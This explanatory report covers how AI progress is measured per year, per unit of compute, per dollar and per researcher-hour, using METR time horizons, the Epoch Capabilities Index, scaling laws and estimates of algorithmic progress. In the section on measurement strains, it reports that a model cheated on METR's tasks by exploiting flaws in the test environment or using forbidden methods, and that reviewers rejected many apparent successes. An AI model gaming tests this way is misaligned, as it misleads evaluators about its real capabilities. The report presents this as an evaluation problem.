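# Measuring AI progress per year, per unit of compute, per dollar or per researcher-hour

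## What is being divided by what when AI progress is measured?

A measure of AI progress divides a gain in capability by the time that passed or the resources used during that gain. The gain is usually the rise in a test score between an older model and a newer one. Researchers mostly divide it by calendar time, computing power ("compute"), money or research work. AI progress can speed up and become more expensive in the same year, because a company that spends far more than before can improve its models faster per year while getting less improvement per dollar.

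### Two capability scores

Most tests of AI models are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark is a poor guide to progress over several years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Two measures avoid this by placing many generations of models on one long scale.

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed, though for some tasks it has only experts'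 estimates. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% version.

The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a human. The model usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

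The measurements are also rough. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the metric's authors gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The same note puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. Errors of this size barely affect a trend that spans many doublings, but they make close comparisons between neighboring models pointless. By May 2026 METR considered any figure above 16 hours unreliable because its suite had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, where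 models remain weaker. For instance, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the work of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in the field. It condenses a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, using a method from educational testing that makes students comparable even when they sat different exams. The method goes back to Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

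expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. On the benchmark ARC-AGI, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%; on WeirdML it needs about 35. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without release dates or compute figures. Dividing capability by time or compute would make little sense if the capability estimate already included them.

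The choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an overall ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Anthropic also runs an internal version of the index, the AECI, which appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The AECI draws on many benchmarks that only Anthropic has, and its values are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, according to the online reference notes *Epoch AI*.

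### Why "twice the progress" depends on the scale

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that measures of AI capability can only rank models, because their scales lack equal steps. They can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap comes from how somebody built the scale. Celsius does have equal steps, so the difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as the difference between 20°C and 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary. Meaningful ratios require the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero.

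The ECI has an arbitrary zero. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and acknowledges in its *FAQ* that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. But it maintains that the steps are equal, so a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis disputes this because the spacing comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula, which counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. A different curve would space the same models differently. Ho and colleagues tried a clipped straight line instead of the S-curve and found that it fitted the data just as well.

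Lewis thinks a different curve would change the fine detail but not the broad picture. He worries more that benchmarks change along with the models. Benchmark designers target whatever separates the current leading models, and the benchmarks released since 2024 lean towards reasoning and have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. A jump in the index could therefore come partly from the change in benchmarks. He calls his evidence for this far from conclusive.

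A two-hour time horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but it doesn't follow that the model is twice as capable. On the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single version change would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept this. Lewis also finds that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about six more percentage points. The same test results therefore show steady growth when measured by the share of tasks completed and exponential growth when measured by the horizon.

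His explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so the exponential comes from human work and would appear even if the models improved steadily. He also considers a reasonable reply, that employers pay for labor by the hour, so a model that can take on tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. But according to METR's January note, doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that people can hand over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complex and need more human attention.

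ECI scores and time horizons are roughly convertible. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, going from one hour to two and from 16 hours to 32 would each be a gain of about five points, even though the second increase is 16 times as large in hours.

### What counts as compute, money and labor

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out, measured in FLOP. Training compute is used to produce one finished model, and research compute is used for experiments, most of which never become a product. Together they make up development compute, so dividing progress by training compute alone leaves out the experiments. Inference compute is used to run a finished model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's development compute and excludes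 inference.

Inference compute complicates the numerator too, because many models score higher the longer they run. In a July 2026 overview of capability metrics, METR describes two ways of handling this. One can fix the spending per task and compare scores, or fix the score and compare what it costs to reach. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Yet METR's overview also cites a finding that performance at the frontier keeps requiring higher spending. Both findings concern the cost of running models, which is separate from the cost of developing them, which a company pays before it has customers for the model.

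Labor used to mean the hours of researchers and engineers. AI systems now do part of this work, and the usual measure of their contribution is labor uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply the useful work researchers do in a given time. AI labor runs on inference compute, which companies have to pay for. Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. If a laboratory counts only human hours, progress per hour will rise as this spending grows, and some of the apparent gain in staff productivity will come from the compute it buys.

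### How the measures fit together

A simple identity connects the calendar rate to each of the inputs:

capability gained per year = capability gained per doubling of an input × doublings of that input per year

Progress per year equals progress per doubling of an input times the number of doublings per year, for any input that is growing. Progress per year can therefore accelerate because each doubling yields more or because the doublings come faster. The difference matters because some inputs, such as spending, cannot keep doubling faster for long. The identity holds whether or not the input caused the progress, so establishing causation requires a model of how research works.

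Whitfill and colleagues use a standard one from the economics of growth. Capability depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is capability (in their case the time horizon), C is training compute, and A is the quality of the methods, set to 1 in some base year. If A has since risen to 3, a training run now achieves what would have taken three times the compute with the old methods. This rise in A is algorithmic progress. The function F turns effective compute into capability, but as Lewis notes, ten times the effective compute need not make a model ten times as capable.

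The methods improve through research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A. E is research compute, L is research labor, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labor relative to compute. The exponent λ determines how much research speeds up when both inputs increase. A positive β means ideas get harder to find. Suppose β is 1 and a laboratory holds its compute and staff constant. A then rises by the same absolute amount each year, say from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, which is growth of 100%, then 50%, then 33%. To keep the percentage steady, the laboratory has to keep adding compute or people.

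Labor appears only in an appendix of their paper. The main version assumes that compute is the sole bottleneck in research, which they acknowledge is contestable. This assumption rules out by construction a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI so quickly that progress runs away without more chips. Much of the disagreement about AI doing its own research is about how large α is and whether it stays constant. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) guesses that overall research and development would go twice as fast only once researcher uplift reached about 3.5. If the speed of research and development is taken to be the speed at which A grows, α × λ is about 0.55.

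In this model, a raw ratio of progress to compute can also overstate the contribution of compute, because it includes gains from better methods. Suppose a laboratory's training compute and the efficiency of its methods both double every year, and its index rises by ten points a year. The raw ratio is ten points per doubling of compute. But effective compute doubles twice each year, so if every doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points, doubling compute with the old methods would have added only five.

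### One laboratory, four answers

Take an invented laboratory over two years. The compute and spending rows show growth over the year before.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points gained | 15 | 30 | |
| Compute | 4-fold (2 doublings) | 16-fold (4 doublings) | |
| Spending | 2-fold (1 doubling) | 8-fold (3 doublings) | |
| Staff hours worked | 1.0 million | 1.2 million | |
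| **Points per year** | 15 | 30 | doubles |
| **Points per doubling of compute** | 7.5 | 7.5 | flat |
| **Points per doubling of spending** | 15 | 10 | falls by a third |
| **Points per million hours** | 15 | 25 | rises by two thirds |

The identity explains why the yearly rate doubled. Each doubling of compute added 7.5 points in both years, but compute doubled four times in year 2 and only twice in year 1. Progress looks worse when measured against spending because each year a dollar bought twice as much compute as the year before. The falling price accounted for one of the two doublings in year 1 but only one of the four in year 2, and the laboratory had to pay for the rest. Progress per researcher-hour looks very good mainly because the staff hardly grew while compute grew rapidly.

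The table counts compute and spending in doublings and labor in plain hours, and its results depend on that choice. Doublings suit compute because each one has tended to bring a similar step in capability. They work badly for labor because the workforce was nearly constant. Hours rose by about a quarter of a doubling in year 2, which would give the absurd figure of 114 points per doubling of labor. Counting compute in plain units would also change the results. If the laboratory used one unit in the year before the table begins, it used 4 in year 1 and 64 in year 2, and points per unit of compute fell to an eighth of the year 1 figure.

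The numerator is just as flexible. At five points per doubling, a laboratory that started from a one-hour time horizon would reach 8 hours after year 1 and 512 hours after year 2. Measured in hours gained, yearly progress would rise 72-fold instead of doubling as it does in points, and progress per doubling of compute would rise 36-fold instead of staying flat. On either scale, the factor by which the yearly rate rises is twice that for the rate per doubling of compute. The gain in capability cancels out of that comparison, so we can know the gap between two denominators without knowing the size of the progress.

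## How fast is AI improving per year?

METR estimates that the time horizon of the best AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since 2023 it has doubled about every four months, or grown roughly sevenfold per year. These figures cover only software-related tasks that a program can grade, and there is far less evidence about other kinds of work. Since spring 2026, the best models have been close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

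### From task times to a doubling time

METR fits its trend through the horizons of individual models, which it reads off S-shaped success curves. In a March analysis of its modeling choices, METR (2026) gives the details. Each model attempts about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The curve has this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

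Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate drops around h. For each model separately, METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of a problem don't count as twenty independent tests.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, because its curve is shallow. METR calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time.

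To estimate the trend, METR takes the models that set a new record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In its 2025 paper, METR compared the exponential with linear growth and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that the exponential fitted far better.

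### The estimates so far

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the original suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The corrected doubling time below comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file.

| Models released | Version | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
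|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2023 | 1.1, corrected | 129 days | 104–158 | 7.1-fold |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | none given | 17-fold |

The yearly rate depends heavily on the year the trend line starts. On version 1.1, moving the start from 2023 to 2024 raises the rate from about 7-fold to 17-fold, but leaves only a handful of record-setting models to fit.

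The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of improvement. The new suite shortened the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth, and little of that change came from adding new models. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new suite better, but says it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

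The March correction affected the trend much less, and the doubling time hardly changed. It fixed an error that had made all the curves too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from the 14.5 hours first reported to 12.0.

The latest figures come from METR's November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which would be tenfold growth per year. METR's position, stated in the update's title (Kinniment et al.), is that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

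### Where the measurement strains

The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks with known human completion times. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured how long people took on only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and Metavert counts only five of 16 hours or more. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached this range in spring 2026. METR's fit gave it a time horizon of 17.4 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55.1, but METR reported only "at least 16 hours".

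Because the suite has so few very long tasks, results on other tasks can shift a leading model's horizon by hours. In its March analysis, METR tested the effect of counting Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, though it had occasionally failed one. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because without those failures the fitted curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

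The estimated task times are also rough. METR found that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are likely to be overestimates, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. When METR tried to correct for this, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR has little confidence in the exact size of the correction.

This error mostly affects recent models, so it makes the trend too steep. An error that inflated every horizon by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged. A line drawn only from the first GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours, February 2026) gives a doubling every 138 days, or every 151 days with the reduced figure for Opus 4.6. An error of a third in the last point has only a modest effect because almost eight doublings separate the two models. The same error would matter more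 over a shorter period, and a METR researcher has warned that systematic mistakes in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He let the data determine the relationship for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour in early 2025. If Fithian is right, some of the growth in those two years required little gain in capability,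 and each doubling since then has required a larger gain.

Cheating has made some results almost unusable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting flaws in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours with the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. At the recent doubling time, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 20 months of progress. METR endorsed none of the three figures and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The problem also goes beyond this model. According to Metavert, METR's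 reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours in a separate study earlier in the year.

### Has progress accelerated?

A shorter doubling time since 2023 suggests acceleration, but it could be a chance result of which start date is chosen. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested for acceleration more carefully, using four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices that it built itself, one from mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code.

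Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each metric. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Others bent upward at different rates, the most extreme being a hyperbola. Another used two separate straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. A flexible curve can fit past data closely, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the error in its predictions for later models, then added the next model and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

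On three of the four metrics, other fits outperformed the single straight line. The two-line version did best overall. It has a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend about two to three times as steep as before. This result held under four ways of selecting the AI models, including one designed to stop frequent releases from looking like faster progress. But several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters for forecasts because two straight lines imply steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies that progress will keep accelerating.

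The two-line curve also relies on hindsight. Somebody extrapolating in early 2024 could not have known that reasoning models were about to appear, or that their arrival would be the right place to split the data. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the speedup.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three metrics that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so companies can train models by trial and error on a large scale.

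There may be no single yearly rate for AI as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. In a January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

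Even within software, the rate of improvement depends on how reliable a model has to be. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours to 12.0 (1.3 doublings), while the 80% horizon rose only from 49 minutes to 70 (half a doubling). The gap may partly reflect the curve fitting, since METR warned in its January note that a single two-parameter curve cannot fit both ends separately. But a company that wants to hand over work without checking it would have seen much less progress than the headline 1.3 doublings.

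### A forecast made from the trend

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. She later explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the record was then about five hours and that the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40.

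The next month, METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. This was still below Cotra's median forecast, but more than half of the doublings she expected had already happened, with ten months left. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and that she now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

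The November reports put the best models at about 40 hours, a work week. If that is right, her January median was too low, but the outcome was close to the top of her original range and well below her revised guess. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Still, it suggests that her main mistake was extending the wrong trend. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in November 2025, a doubling every 196 days gives about 20 hours at the end of 2026, while a doubling every 129 days gives about 42. METR published its faster post-2023 estimate two weeks after her forecast.

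Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. One person has to keep a one-hour debugging problem in mind, whereas a team can divide a year-long software project into parts. METR already excludes tasks that split trivially, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. But most very long projects split to some extent. If AI systems become good at dividing up projects, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of almost any size. The horizon would then rise sharply without a matching improvement in skill at individual pieces of work. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since somebody still has to understand how the pieces fit together.

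### What calendar time can and cannot tell us

The yearly rate of progress is easy to calculate from public information, because release dates are known and outsiders can test a public model without learning what it cost or how many people worked on it. Measuring progress per unit of input often requires a company's cooperation. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

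People also plan in years, so small differences in the doubling time matter in practice. METR's January note extends the seven-month trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Metavert uses the faster rate since 2023 and projects the same horizon by mid-2027. A government that needs two years to pass a law would have time to respond before 2030 but not before mid-2027.

Release dates are an imperfect measure of progress, though, because a company may publish a model months after it first had the capability. Metavert reports that in early 2026, when the public frontier was at about 12 hours, METR thought the companies' internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more. If companies start holding models back for longer, public progress will appear to slow even if development continues at the same pace.

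AI progress comes from compute, methods and research work, not from the passage of time, so the trend per year stays straight only while their combined effect grows steadily. If compute began to grow more slowly, as in the scenario that Whitfill and colleagues model, the change would not be visible in the trend until weaker models than expected had come out.

The same problem makes a sudden jump hard to interpret. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were released in quick succession, considers four explanations. The jump could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it cannot repeat. Models could have learned general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that each advance sped up the next. The first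 two would mean a return to the old trend, and the last two would mean further acceleration. Todd thought the first two most plausible. He proposed watching whether Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about six hours, which would amount to six months of progress in two. METR's estimate for the early version was 3.1 hours, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.7, which is too wide to settle the question.

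By November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, was arguing that AI had already sped up Anthropic's research dramatically, and that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. A plot of capability against dates cannot show in advance whether it will compound, and forecasts can depend heavily on this. According to METR's January note, changing a single assumption in one well-known forecasting model about how quickly the doublings speed up moves the arrival of a fully automated AI programmer from 2028 to 2050.

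## How much progress does computing power buy?

Training a model with more compute improves it by a fairly predictable amount, but each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute. Better methods reduce the compute needed, though estimates of how fast range from less than twofold to about 60-fold per year. Whitfill and colleagues argue that developing better methods also requires compute for experiments. If so, the time horizon should grow in proportion to development compute, and its growth should slow when growth in compute slows.

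### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates training compute to performance, fitted to models of different sizes. Most scaling laws describe the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The usual form is a power law:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, a is a constant, and the floor is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent b determines how quickly the rest, the excess loss, shrinks as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured exponent of 0.093 for a modern language model. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the excess loss by 19%. Three tenfold increases reduce an excess loss of 1 to 0.81, then 0.65, then 0.53, and each requires ten times as much extra compute as the one before. Halving the excess loss takes about 1,700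 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), using different data, found an exponent of 0.154, at which halving the excess loss takes about 90 times the compute.

Lower loss does not correspond neatly to greater skill at tasks, but tests of skill show a similar pattern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model scoring 50% would rise to 69% with the first tenfold increase and 83% with the second.

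Whitfill and colleagues estimate that when methods stay the same, the time horizon grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.454. Doubling the horizon then takes 4.6 times the compute, so going from one hour to four takes about 21 times.

The best models have improved faster than growth in training compute alone would allow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that they gain 0.55 units per year on its original scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With unchanged methods, a gain of that size would take about 26 times the training compute. But the compute used for the largest models has grown only about fivefold per year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Better methods would have to account for the remaining factor of about five.

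### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are leftovers of this kind. Researchers work out how much of the improvement compute can explain and attribute the rest to methods, a category that usually includes better training data. For the time horizon, the calculation is:

ln(yearly gain from methods) = ln(yearly growth of the horizon) / γ − ln(yearly growth of training compute)

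Here γ is the exponent of 0.454. Whitfill and colleagues get a gain of about 3.5 times per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does much the same with its capability index, estimating the effect of compute from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models within each generation share a training recipe and differ in size.

An older approach fits one statistical model to many AI systems at once. Anson Ho and colleagues used it in 2024 and summarize the work in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their main result, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

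The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, studied how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. For each capability level, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model.

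In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a controlled experiment. They took a published model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using different combinations of design and dataset, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

| Estimate | What the models must match | Models from | Gain per year | Stated range |
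|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, at small scale | 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Text prediction | 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5-fold | 2–37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability index | 2023–2025 | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| MIRI | A capability level already reached | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2–200 |

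The estimates are very sensitive to the assumed effect of compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Llama 2 models imply a 4-fold gain per year and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold gain. Compute appeared to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the progress was attributed to methods.

The choice of period matters just as much. With fivefold growth in compute, the formula above gives a gain from methods of about 3.4-fold for METR's 2019–2025 trend (3.6-fold growth per year) and 15-fold for the faster trend since 2023 (7.1-fold growth per year).

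MIRI's figure is higher mainly because catching up is easier than leading. A follower can train on the outputs of a stronger model, and the leader may have used far more compute than it needed to. Ho gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Sustained for a year, that rate would be a 240-million-fold gain. MIRI's catch-up rate helps predict how soon many more groups will be able to build today's best models, but not how fast the best models will improve.

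Mertens and colleagues find a similar split. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025, but compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the highest-scoring models. That share is probably too high. The early leader in their data is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and starting from a smaller, weaker model exaggerates how much compute the leading companies added.

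Some of the apparent agreement between estimates is also misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the halving time at six to eight months. One measures training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the prices of running models.

Ho now doubts his 2024 result, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess for current progress is nevertheless higher than the 2024 figure, at about 10-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 figure, this estimate includes the training that follows the initial training on text.

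### Gains that depend on scale

If methods became 10 times more efficient every year, they would be about a million times more efficient after six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, but to Ho their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. He suggests that better data and a few innovations that help more as models get bigger also contributed to the measured gains.

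Patel and Han found that, in their small models, better datasets reduced the compute needed 12-fold from 2019 to 2025, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. They warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant, since much of it made very large training runs possible.

Gundlach and colleagues tested for effects of scale. The 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. To try to account for it, they removed individual innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. All the changes they tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold, including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the type behind today's language models.

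The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a moderate loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Transformers have a larger exponent in their power law, so this ratio keeps rising as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023 but far below the largest. They estimated that at this scale, switching to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of data by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,360. The switch to Transformers and the better balance, the two innovations whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of that gain, counted in doublings.

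Measured algorithmic progress can continue without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers that differ only in training compute. As compute grows, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% per year, while they remain twice as efficient as standard Transformers.

The extrapolation is long because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of the number in leading models. Researchers have also spent little effort on scaling up LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With less compute, they might have looked for other improvements.

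### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues start from the growth model introduced earlier, with time horizon Y, training compute C, quality of methods A and research compute E. In the steps below, g(Y) is the growth rate of Y, and likewise for the other quantities.

**Step 1.** The time horizon depends on effective compute, Y = F(A × C). Its growth rate is therefore the growth of effective compute multiplied by γ, the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%:

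g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A))

**Step 2.** Research improves the methods. If research compute is the only input that matters, then dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g(A) ∝ E^λ / A^β

For g(A) to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction have to grow equally fast, so λ × g(E) = β × g(A). If methods improve faster than that, the bottom grows faster than the top and progress slows. If they improve more slowly, progress speeds up. Growth therefore settles at:

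g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

At recent rates of compute growth, half of any gap closes within months.

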